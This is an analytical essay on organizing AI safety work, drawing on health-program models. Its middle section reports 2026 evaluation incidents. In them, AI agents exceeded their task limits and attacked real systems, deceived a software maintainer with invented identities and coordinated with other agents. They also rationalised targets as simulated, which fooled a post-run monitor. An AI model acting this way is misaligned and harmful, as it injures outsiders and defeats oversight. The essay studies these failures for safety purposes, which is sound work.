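Removing a shared cause is sometimes too expensive. In Walsh and Warren's comparison, preventing deaths with clean water cost far more than preventing them with vaccines and simple treatments. A defense can also work without removing the cause, as Narayanan and Kapoor intend their resilience measures to do.

The best evidence that AI harms can share a remedy is a sort of emergent misalignment in reverse, in which training on good behavior generalizes. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used realistic situations from health, science, education and other fields to train OpenAI models in traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in fields outside the training, and the gains persisted when testers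 pressured them to misbehave.

A replication by Samyani and Jozdien (2026), *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main findings on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on other models. They suggest that their training data may have been too poor for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. They had to make their own data because OpenAI had not released the details of its data, so the weaker results are only modest evidence against the method. Good behavior can probably spread between domains, but nobody has shown that it spreads reliably or does much against expert attackers.

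### When alignment makes misuse easier

A more basic difficulty is that a remedy for one harm could increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that some alignment methods may make catastrophic misuse more likely. They are writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as future AI that surpasses people at practically all intellectual work.

They argue that a dictator who wanted to use a misaligned AGI to seize power could not rely on it to carry out a long plan. Alignment makes a system predictable and useful, and therefore a better tool for whoever controls it. A perfectly aligned AGI would do whatever its controllers wanted, including subjugating everyone else.

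They do not think the conflict is inevitable. A system could be aligned with the interests of everyone it affects, not just its owner, and so refuse to help a dictator. It could also be aligned well enough to prevent a takeover but not well enough to be a dependable weapon. They also distinguish between a system that keeps its original goals and one that updates its goals whenever its controllers' goals change. The adaptable system is less likely to drift into misalignment but easier to misuse.

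In practice, they expect people to get around an inclusive form of alignment. Designers, and anyone else who has a system's weights, can retrain it with the same methods that made it safe. The table summarizes their view of the main approaches.

| Approach | What it is for | Likely effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human or AI feedback | Helpful, honest and harmless answers | Mixed: helpfulness and honesty serve malicious users too, while harmlessness hinders them |
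| Changing a model's internal activity | Direct control over traits such as honesty | Higher, because people with access can push the traits the other way |
| Corrigibility | Letting people correct a system | Higher, because a new controller can redirect it |
| Robustness | Stable behavior under unusual or hostile inputs | Lower, because it makes a model harder to trick |
| Governance, such as outside risk assessments | Slower and more careful development | Lower |

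Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also point out a drawback to the approach in the robustness row. A perfectly robust system would be hard to redirect for good purposes as well as bad ones, so robustness could make things worse if the system's original goals were wrong. They see fewer such conflicts in governance. For example, reducing competitive pressure between developers should lower the risks of both takeover and misuse.

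Their argument refutes the simple claim that progress on alignment reduces every AI harm, but it is much less persuasive as a reason to spend less on alignment. They describe the matter as necessarily speculative, and the size of the effect depends on what would happen without the extra research. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to make models follow instructions, so they would do most of that work anyway, and a charity that paid for more of it would add little to either safety or misuse. Research on detecting deception is different because customers rarely pay for it directly and it gives a criminal hardly any new control over a model.

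A funder who wants to reduce several harms at once should therefore choose among core problems as carefully as among threats. "Alignment" is too broad a category to guide that choice, because it covers both training a model to obey and checking whether it is telling the truth.

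## The cyber evaluation incidents of 2026 as a test case

In the summer of 2026, evaluators testing AI agents' hacking ability found that some agents had attacked real people and companies. Cybersecurity specialists ran the tests as domain work, but nobody had asked the agents to attack outsiders, so the failure was misalignment rather than misuse. We can therefore use the incidents to ask which way of organizing safety work would have foreseen or stopped a real failure.

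### The UK institute's test

AISI measures hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In July 2026 it ran one such exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes two deliberate choices that made the attacks possible. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' cyber filters were off so that AISI could see the most the models could do.

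In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found that the actions caused no real-world harm, but said several came close.

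Nine runs in 43 is about one in five, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. That agent's misbehavior may therefore have contributed to several of the nine cases.

The activity went on for three days before general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI then stopped the runs within about an hour. Part of the cause was an error in some prompts, which led agents to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. The error can't fully explain the activity, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

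### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic found similar cases in its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in seven runs, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompts told the agents that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. The cyber filters were off here too.

| Model | What it did | How it described the target |
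|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Part of a simulation |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into an outside system after its assigned target shut down | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognized a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and copied and changed user records | A real company that was part of the exercise |
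| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after accidentally making its own target unreachable | Part of the exercise |

The Opus 4.6 agent first tried eight times to give up and end the task, but another setup error kept the command from working.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had written that their targets were simulated. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the company's statement that its guardrails would have blocked the behavior. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. If the investigation had ended in July, the obvious remedy would have been to correct the network settings, and the fault in the models might have gone unexamined.

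### Biased reasoning and recklessness

The September assessment identified two faults. *Biased reasoning* means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing. *Recklessness* means continuing a task even when this could cause harm.

To test for bias, the investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the material it had received during its incident, one piece at a time and without the context. The copies classified 79 percent of the pieces as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's output had clearly identified the system as real after only about 1 percent of its actions.

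The investigators also used *resampling*, in which they edited the record of a run and restarted the model from that point. In one experiment, they added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of restarts, up from about 11 percent, but it still went ahead roughly 45 percent of the time, about as often as before. When a message said outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model never used its original route, but in 22 percent of restarts it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

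A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of restarts when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three more steps since reading it. An instruction given at the start of a run that lasts many hours may therefore have little effect.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly described its target as a real company but assumed it had permission. A notice prohibiting access reduced the share of restarts in which it engaged with the company from 69 to 23 percent, and a more forceful note from the operator stopped it completely. Clearer instructions might have prevented that incident, while Mythos 5 seems to have needed different training. So similar attacks had somewhat different causes, even among one company's models.

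AISI's October follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), found much the same fault in the UK case. AISI recreated the situation in a simulation and edited the agent's summary of its earlier work. After 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in every sample. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

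Six of the seven models in that experiment often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. A questionnaire about ethics would have made their behavior look better than it was.

Both investigations relied heavily on what the models wrote about their own actions, which may not show what caused those actions. The two groups also shared findings as they worked, so their conclusions are not fully independent. Anthropic has arranged for METR to investigate its four incidents, and in October AISI was giving METR access to the UK transcripts for a separate review. The detailed analysis published by then came from the model's developer and the organization that ran the test.

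### Was the fault specific to hacking?

A capture-the-flag score measures whether an agent can break into a system, not whether it has the judgment to leave other people's systems alone. Similar lapses of judgment had already appeared outside cybersecurity. In a business test, Claude Fable 5, a model closely related to Mythos 5, found reasons to take part in price-fixing after calling it unethical. During training, Mythos 5 had used a colleague's payment card without clear permission, reasoning correctly that the task was only a simulation.

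Anthropic then built two kinds of simulated test. One recreated the faulty cyber exercises and measured how many runs included at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. The other used ordinary coding and data tasks that an agent could not finish without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it works in. The table also includes results from Järviniemi and colleagues, who ran 100 simulated cyber scenarios and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

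| Model | Severe harm in a cyber exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in other coding | Tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | Not tested |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | Not tested |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | Not tested |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | Not tested |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
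| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

The coding results show that agents also overstep boundaries outside cybersecurity. But the eight models' rankings on Anthropic's two tests have a correlation of zero. If one trait were behind both results, the models that did badly on one test should usually have done badly on the other. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in the coding tasks but did something severely harmful in a third of the cyber runs. Sonnet 4.6 did worst in the coding tasks but fairly well in the cyber exercise.

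Eight models are too few to settle the question, and Anthropic warns against relying on their exact order, which depends on details of the automated tester. Still, the table gives little reason to think one general test of judgment could replace a test in each domain, so detecting a shared fault may require domain specialists.

The newer models' improvement is also uncertain. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was fake. They may also have behaved better because they recognized the tests. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs and stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

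A low score can also reflect a lack of skill. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the main reasons it gave were practical obstacles. A more skilled model with the same judgment might have gone ahead. An evaluator therefore needs to know both what a model can do and why it stopped, and a cyber team can judge the first more easily than the second.

The best evidence of a shared cause comes from another experiment. In July, OpenAI had disclosed an incident that included an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic recreated a simplified version of that attack. None of the eight models in the table carried it out. Anthropic also tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in settings that encouraged cheating, and this model carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs. The result resembles emergent misalignment and shows that bad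 habits from training can lead to a cyberattack, though not that they caused the real incidents. Anthropic suspects that such habits explain much of the difference between models, but it found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

### Filters, isolation and monitors

Cyber filters, which are designed to stop criminals from getting help, would also have stopped these agents. Anthropic ran the filters from Fable 5 and two later models on records of the three main incidents, and every filter triggered within the first 7,000 tokens. Even when the filters were given only the agents' actions, they flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in each record, including many before the agent had reached the internet. One flag is enough to end a session. This is strong evidence for domain safeguards, which would have worked even if nobody understood why the models misbehaved.

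But the filters would also have stopped the exercises. They probably triggered so early because the instructions described an attack, and evaluators turn them off for that reason. Anthropic also supplies Mythos 5 without the safety filters in Fable 5 to invited organizations for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Isolating the test systems from the internet has no such drawback for most tests, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four of its incidents. It is easier than improving a model's judgment and much more likely to work. These advantages support good security engineering rather than organizing by threat, because a sealed environment also contains an agent doing biology or ordinary programming. Isolation is also less useful after release, since many customers want agents that can send messages,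 buy things and change files on real systems.

General-purpose monitors had mixed results. One of Anthropic's monitors checks records after a run, mainly for sabotage in any domain. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. This was a common-cause failure, since the same bad reasoning led both the agent and the monitor to the wrong conclusion.

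However, hiding the reasoning does not work in every case. The monitor caught the unreleased research model only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it.

Another monitor, which checks an agent's actions before they happen, would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's. Anthropic's newer blocking monitors caught the behavior reliably, but they have not yet been shown to work on an unfamiliar kind of failure. The cyber filters were the more dependable protection in these incidents.

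### Why nobody foresaw it

Anthropic's alignment auditors tested Mythos 5 before release but did not find that it had a fault this serious. They had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its rules. Someone who regularly runs cyber exercises would know that they break in this way, but an alignment researcher might not think of it.

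AISI's cyber evaluators had the opposite blind spot. They did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people, because models with alignment training had not clearly needed such instructions. They were assuming that the models would avoid deception without being told to, which Anthropic's auditors had not tested under these conditions.

Part of the failure was in ordinary risk management within the cyber domain. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and admitted that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as the models improved. AISI's findings on cheating in cyber evaluations were a related warning, but they were published on July 21, four days before the attacks began, which left little time to respond. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger, but both involve an agent breaking the rules to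 finish its task.

Anthropic also had a possible remedy, a set of impossible training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with these tasks and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

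In a later experiment, Anthropic trained an intermediate version of the model with a broader set of alignment tasks. It averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The company now considers the omission a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

That decision shows why a general alignment team may not be enough. The team had produced something useful, but its benefit was hard to see in the available tests, while everyone who tried the model could tell it was harder to use. A better measurement might have changed the decision. It would have required a realistic setting in which the fault appeared, and cyber exercises turned out to be one.

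### What the two organizations changed

AISI is adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and checks that each task can be solved within its rules. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI also searched nearly four million messages from past evaluations for similar behavior.

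Anthropic added monitors that halt a training or evaluation run if a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It also set new requirements for outside partners that test models without cyber filters. It is expanding the alignment training it had cut back for Mythos 5, and its pre-release tests now include a faulty capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution.

Most of these changes are useful beyond cybersecurity. A chemistry team that gives an agent access to laboratory software also needs network limits and someone watching the run. The new alignment tests are different because they need cyber expertise to be realistic. One is the September test in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), run before the model's public release.

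### What a few incidents can show about organization

The incidents cannot show which arrangement is better overall. Both organizations had cyber specialists and alignment researchers, so we cannot compare them with an organization that had only one kind. The conditions were also unusual. The filters were off, the agents had instructions to attack something, and many of the tasks were very hard or impossible, so the rates from the simulations do not measure how often an ordinary customer's agent would do anything similar.

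Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other incident of similar or greater severity. This gives some support to treating the problem as mostly a cyber one. But a model with poor judgment can do serious damage only where it has the necessary tools and access, and cyber exercises supply both. As companies give agents more access in other kinds of work, the same fault could become dangerous there too. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents with models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, which makes it less likely that the problem is specific to one developer's training.

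These few incidents are enough to show that an evaluator can't tell from a hacking score whether an agent will respect the limits of its task, and that a safeguard against criminals can also stop a misaligned agent. Cyber specialists alone could have prevented the attacks through isolation, but they might have fixed the network without addressing the model's judgment. Alignment researchers alone would have been more likely to look for the fault in the model, but they would have had no cyber filters and might never have built the exercise that revealed the problem.

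## Mixed arrangements and how to set the balance

An organization that employs both domain specialists and alignment researchers has to decide how the two groups will work together and how to divide money between them. Health ministries have tried several ways of combining vertical and horizontal programs, and the best-known one comes from Mexico.

### The diagonal approach

Julio Frenk's *Tender puentes* (2007) calls the choice between vertical and horizontal programs a false dilemma. Frenk, who was Mexico's health minister from 2000 to 2006, and the epidemiologist Jaime Sepúlveda recommended a *diagonal approach* instead. *The 'diagonal' approach to Global Fund financing* (Ooms, Van Damme and colleagues, 2008) quotes their definition of it as using "explicit intervention priorities to drive the required improvements into the health system." A ministry picks a few urgent treatments, and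 the staff training, money and drug supplies it has to organize to deliver them also benefit other patients.

*Aumento de la sobrevida en menores de cinco años en México* (Sepúlveda, Bustreo and colleagues, 2007) describes how Mexico gradually expanded a polio campaign into regular contact between clinics and households, through which health workers could deliver almost any simple treatment. Before 1985, public clinics vaccinated children only when mothers asked. The government then introduced a polio vaccination day, which grew into vaccination weeks. In 1989–1990 a measles epidemic killed about 6,000 people, and a national survey found that only 42 percent of children aged one to four had all their vaccines. The government responded with a universal vaccination program and a computer record for each of nearly 12 million children. Within three years coverage was above 92 percent. From 1993,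 health workers used twice-yearly National Health Weeks to offer vitamin A, deworming drugs and rehydration salts along with the vaccines.

Deaths of children under five fell from 64 to 23 per 1,000 births between 1980 and 2005. Sepúlveda and colleagues say they could not establish that the programs caused this, and the timing only partly supports that explanation. Child deaths fell by 20 percent between 1980 and 1985, before most of the programs existed, and by 24 percent between 1990 and 1995, when the programs were expanding fastest. Deaths from diarrhea fit the explanation better, falling by 24 percent in the first period and 61 percent in the second. Women's schooling and sanitation also improved over the same years.

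Frenk's own example is a public insurance scheme that began in 2004 and guaranteed its members more than 250 treatments. From the list of treatments, the government could see what it had to pay for and what clinics had to be able to do. Maternal deaths, one of the priorities, fell by 3.9 percent a year in 2000–2005, compared with 1.8 percent a year in the 1990s, though Frenk accepts that other factors may have contributed.

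International agencies soon adopted the idea, with less evidence of success. Marchal, Cavalli and Kegels (2009), in *Global Health Actors Claim To Support Health System Strengthening*, wrote that nobody had yet documented a successful example of the diagonal approach that WHO and the Global Fund proposed. They found that most agencies used the phrase "health system strengthening" for whatever their own programs needed. For instance, a region may have low vaccination rates because poor rural housing and supervision leave it with too few nurses. A vaccine program can pay nurses extra for vaccination days and reach its target without improving either. Mexico's experience partly answers this criticism, but the Mexican government set its own priorities. In Uganda in 2005, by contrast, three AIDS funders had $167 million between them, while the health ministry had $112 million for everything.

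Ooms and colleagues support the approach but warn that it needs extra money. They estimated that a global fund would need about $28 billion a year to bring public health spending in poor countries up to $40 per person. Donors had just pledged the existing Global Fund a little over $3 billion a year. Spreading that sum over general services as well could have weakened the AIDS programs without improving those services much.

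Mexico also shows that shared capacity decays. *Elimination and reemergence of measles in Mexico* (Mojica-López, Huchim-Lara and Paredes-Ceballos, 2026) estimates that between 2006 and 2024 the country gave 22.5 million fewer doses of measles vaccine than its children needed. First-dose coverage was 62 percent in a 2022 survey. Measles returned in 2025, and about 92 percent of people who caught it that year had no record of vaccination.

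In AI safety, the UK institute is adding live monitoring after its agents attacked outsiders. This comes close to a diagonal program, since other teams could use the monitoring too. But the criticism by Marchal and colleagues also applies here. A cyber team has good reason to pay for monitoring because it needs it for its own tests, but much less reason to pay for research into why the model reasoned badly. A funder who wants that research from a cyber program should give the research its own budget line and name a team outside cybersecurity that must be able to use the results.

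Frenk had another reason for keeping explicit targets. According to a report on the *XVII International AIDS Conference*, he warned in 2008 that strengthening a health system without priorities usually helps the affluent most. Similarly, a team that builds general AI testing tools could end up mostly serving the product teams that ask for the most help.

### When a separate program makes sense

Atun and colleagues generally prefer integrated services but list several circumstances in which a vertical program may be better. The table pairs five of these circumstances with the threat domain where each seems most relevant.

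| Condition in health | Threat domain | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| General services are too weak to deliver something urgent | Biological weapons | Yes: no general method makes models refuse reliably, so filters and DNA screening have to provide protection now |
| An emergency needs a rapid response | Cyberattack | Yes, for a time: in 2026 a model found serious flaws faster than maintainers could patch them |
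| A specialized unit gains from a large volume of similar work | Criminal misuse | In part: testing is repetitive, but a central team could do it |
| The target group avoids general services or cannot reach them | Manipulation | Loosely: some operators run models on their own computers |
| The work needs rare skills | Loss of control | Yes: few people know both AI and the analysis of accidents |

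Economies of scale are a weaker reason for a separate program than they seem. To test whether models help criminals, the AI Security Institute and other government bodies wrote requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them to make a large set, and ran the set on many models. Another language model graded the answers. This work resembles cataract surgery, one of Atun and colleagues' examples, because a unit gets quicker and better at it with repetition. But they also point out that hospitals in rich countries often concentrate a specialty in one unit without making it a separate program. Similarly, a central testing team could run the crime-related requests along with everyone else's, as long as police experts wrote them.

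The condition about hard-to-reach groups fits AI least well. Health programs send special teams to people who inject drugs because many would benefit from treatment but avoid clinics for fear of arrest. A propagandist with an open-weight model does not want to be reached, so a manipulation team would have to work through social media companies and election officials instead. The need to work with these partners is also a good reason for a separate program, but it is a different reason from the one in health.

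Under the first condition, a ministry starts vertical programs because its general services are weak. If it keeps doing this, Atun and colleagues expect a patchwork of uncoordinated services, so they want it to strengthen the general services at the same time. An AI company that only added filters would have the same problem.

### Ending a program or linking it

Atun and colleagues describe two designs for a vertical program. The first is time-limited, with a plan from the start for moving the work into general services. The second is permanent, with formal links to the rest of the system.

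The time-limited design suits a surge of patching after a new model appears. The program should end when it meets a condition, such as maintainers being able to fix serious flaws within 90 days, because a fixed date could arrive just as the next model makes the problem worse. The funder should write that condition into the program's founding terms, because once a program exists, its staff and suppliers have a stake in keeping it. In parts of eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, tuberculosis and HIV services resisted integration for years, and opponents dismissed the horizontal alternative as foreign and naive.

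Atun and colleagues cite advice from Unger and others that general services should have the capacity to do a program's work before taking it over, and that the program's management and daily operations should move together. If a company moved its patching staff into ordinary engineering teams but left their budget with the old program, the staff would answer to one manager and depend on another for money.

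AI safety needs a permanent program on biological weapons because both the pathogens and the models will remain. In health care, a program of this kind shares governance, planning and some funding with the general system at the top level. In daily work, it delivers services through ordinary clinics, its managers meet regularly with their counterparts in the general system, and the two groups write common guidelines on when to refer a patient.

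An AI biology team could copy most of this. It could run its tests on the shared platform and take part in the same release decision as the cyber team. A written rule for passing on unexpected findings would be the equivalent of a referral guideline and would take little effort. If a model appears to be hiding its ability on a biology test, for example, the rule would cover which alignment researcher receives the transcript, how soon, and whether testing stops in the meantime.

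### Matrix organization

A company can also put the same person in both structures. In a *matrix organization*, employees have one manager for their discipline and another for their current project. The Project Management Institute's *The Matrix Organization* traces the idea to the aerospace industry, where companies had many projects that were not especially large but were too complex for any one discipline. Managers wanted a single person responsible for each project, but they did not want to pay for a complete set of engineers on every one.

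A specialist in detecting sandbagging could belong to a measurement group and spend six months with the biology team. The measurement lead would check her methods, and the biology lead would tell her which abilities matter and when the next model is due. She would return with a better idea of how biology tests go wrong, and the company would not have to hire a specialist for every domain.

The main drawback is divided authority. PMI's *Shifting gears to matrix* reports the criticism that, without a single line of command, decisions suffer and holding anyone accountable becomes very hard. Suppose the biology lead wants the test finished by Friday, but the measurement lead thinks the result will be worthless without another two weeks. The specialist cannot satisfy both, and if the model later proves dangerous, each manager can blame the other. Gallup lists overload, conflicting roles and poor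 coordination among the problems employees face in such teams.

How managers divide their influence seems to matter. Katz and Allen (1981), in *Project performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix*, studied almost 100 research and development teams in ten technology organizations. Projects did best when the project manager had more influence in the wider organization and the manager of the discipline had more influence over technical details. Performance was also better when the two managers had balanced influence over pay and promotion. These are correlations, and success may well give a project manager more influence.

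For the sandbagging specialist, this would mean that the biology lead decides what to test and makes the case for it to senior management, while the measurement lead decides whether the method is sound. Both would have a say in her promotion. Because delay can be dangerous in safety work, a single named person must also be able to stop a test or hold back a release without waiting for both managers to agree.

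### An illustrative model of the split

None of these arrangements determines how much money should go to each kind of work. In health economics, *Decision rules for allocation of finances to health systems strengthening* (Morton, Thomas and Smith, 2016) presents a mathematical model that divides a budget between disease projects and general programs, and illustrates it with infectious diseases in sub-Saharan Africa. The simpler model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

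Suppose there are *n* threat domains of equal size, each with a risk of 1 before anyone spends money on it. A share *s* of each domain's risk comes from a cause that all the domains have in common, and the rest is specific to that domain. A funder spends *v* on each domain and *h* on the shared problem. The risk left in each domain is

*(1 − s) ÷ (1 + v) + s ÷ (1 + h ÷ k)*

The first unit of money spent on a domain halves its specific risk, while the second lowers it only from a half to a third of its original level. Spending on the shared risk also has diminishing returns, but it takes *k* units to halve that risk, so *k* measures how difficult the shared problem is.

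To find the best split, the funder compares what a little more money would achieve in each place. In one domain, it reduces the total risk at a rate of (1 − s) ÷ (1 + v)². On the shared problem, the rate is n × s × k ÷ (k + h)², where *n* appears because every domain benefits. If either rate were higher, moving money there would reduce the total risk. At the best split the two rates are therefore equal:

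*(1 − s) ÷ (1 + v)² = n × s × k ÷ (k + h)²*

Rearranging and taking square roots gives

*(k + h) ÷ (1 + v) = √(n × s × k ÷ (1 − s))*

The exception is when even the first unit of resources devoted to the shared problem would do less good than the last unit devoted to a domain, in which case the shared problem gets nothing.

With four domains and a total budget of 8, each domain gets *v* = (8 − *h*) ÷ 4. If *s* is 0.3 and *k* is 4, the square root is about 2.62, and solving for *h* gives 2.33, or 29 percent of the budget. The table shows this case and three others, along with the risk left under simpler policies.

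| Shared part of risk (s) | Difficulty (k) | Best share for shared problem | Risk left at best split | Risk left if half goes to each | Risk left if all goes to domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 29% | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 71% | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 16 | 0% | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 16 | 64% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The first two results are the same split with the shares reversed. When k is 4, halving the shared risk costs as much as halving the specific risk in all four domains, so whichever part of the risk is larger gets more of the money. The smaller part still gets 29 percent because the first units spent on each part do the most good.

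In the third case, the shared problem is four times as difficult and causes only 30 percent of the risk. The best split narrowly gives it nothing, because with all the money in the domains, another unit there would reduce risk at a rate of 0.078, compared with 0.075 for the first unit on the shared problem. If the budget doubled to 16, the easy gains in the domains would be used up and the best share for the shared problem would rise to 28 percent. The budget here is everyone's combined spending, so a small charity might rightly put all its money into shared research if governments and companies were already paying for most of the useful domain work.

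The fourth case is less intuitive. The shared problem is just as difficult, but it gets 64 percent of the money because spending on the domains can reduce only 30 percent of the risk, and its returns soon fall. The difficulty affects the outcome more than the split, since 0.70 of the risk remains, compared with 0.48 when the problem is easier. Work on a hard problem can therefore deserve most of the money even though it will achieve less than work on an easier one.

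In this model, a funder who doesn't know which case is real can still do fairly well, because avoiding the extremes lowers risk more than finding the exact optimum does. If all four cases are equally likely, the best single choice is to spend 44 percent on the shared problem, which leaves an average risk of 0.57. Perfect knowledge of *s* and *k* would lower that only to 0.55, while spending everything on the domains would leave 0.67 and everything on the shared problem 0.75.

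### Where the model fails

The model assumes that domain safeguards do nothing about harm from shared causes, but cyber filters would have stopped the misaligned agents of 2026. At the opposite extreme, domain spending might reduce shared and specific risks equally well. The risk left would then be the formula's value with both parts divided by 1 + v:

*[(1 − s) + s ÷ (1 + h ÷ k)] ÷ (1 + v)*

When s is 0.7 and k is 4, the best share for the shared problem drops from 71 to 26 percent, and in the other three cases it is zero. This change weakens the case for shared work more than any other. The truth is probably in between, since a shared fault can also defeat a safeguard, as it did one of Anthropic's monitors.

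The model also errs in the other direction by treating the two kinds of spending as separate, when shared work can make domain work more productive. Morton and colleagues included this effect in their health model. Their example is a donor who buys bed nets for a country whose health ministry cannot deliver them before the rainy season ends. In a seminar on the same research, the economist Peter Smith said a health system can be strengthened by improving the quality of the platform that delivers services, relaxing limits on its capacity, or building a new platform that several programs can use. The AI counterparts might be more reliable tests, more engineers to run them, and a new secure site for testing agents. If such investments made each domain team more effective, the shared problem should receive more funding than the formula gives it.

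Research results are also much less certain than the smooth curve suggests. Suppose the shared project has an even chance of working as the formula predicts and otherwise achieves nothing. In the fourth case, its best share falls from 64 to 39 percent. Some research may produce nothing until it reaches a certain size, for instance because it needs a large training run. The rule of equal marginal returns fails there because a small grant would be wasted, so the funder should pay for either the whole project or none of it. Funding in stages reduces the loss if early experiments can show whether the approach is promising.

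The model also assumes that spending never does harm, although a method that makes systems more obedient could increase misuse. It gives every domain the same *s*, but shared causes probably account for more of the risk from loss of control than of the risk from biological weapons, where laboratory skills and materials matter a great deal.

### What would help estimate the unknowns

No one knows *s* or *k* for AI. The most direct way to estimate *s* is to reduce a suspected shared cause and measure how failures change in each domain. A developer could train two versions of a model that differ only in one alignment method, then run the cyber, biology and fraud tests on both. If the method halved the suspected fault and cut cyber failures by 15 percent, the fault would account for about 30 percent of those failures. Without a separate measure of the fault, the developer could not tell whether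 a small drop in failures meant that the method was weak or that the fault was unimportant.

Incident records can provide a second estimate. Investigators from several domains could agree on a list of causes in advance, classify each incident or near miss, and count how much of the harm came from causes that appear in more than one domain. But frequent, minor incidents would dominate the count, and their causes may differ from those of a catastrophe.

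Fault tree analysis is useful for harms that have not happened. The AI Security Institute's autonomous systems researchers have already borrowed it from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers start with an accident and work backward through the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. If the biology and cyber teams drew trees too, a failure that appeared in all of them, such as a monitor that relies on the model's own account, would be a possible shared cause. Experts would still have to guess how likely each failure is.

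Estimating *k* requires a record of what shared research has achieved for its cost. Evaluators would have to measure a fault such as deception every year in models of the same ability, and compare the change with spending. *Vertical dominance* (2025), an article on global health funding, blames cost-effectiveness estimates and randomized trials for a bias against horizontal work. AI safety funding could develop the same bias, because a filter's effect shows up in one test while the benefits of a better training method are spread over many. Funders could partly correct for this by asking researchers and outside specialists to forecast a project's results in every domain before it starts. If several well-run projects fell far short of their forecasts, funders would have reason to raise their estimate of *k*.
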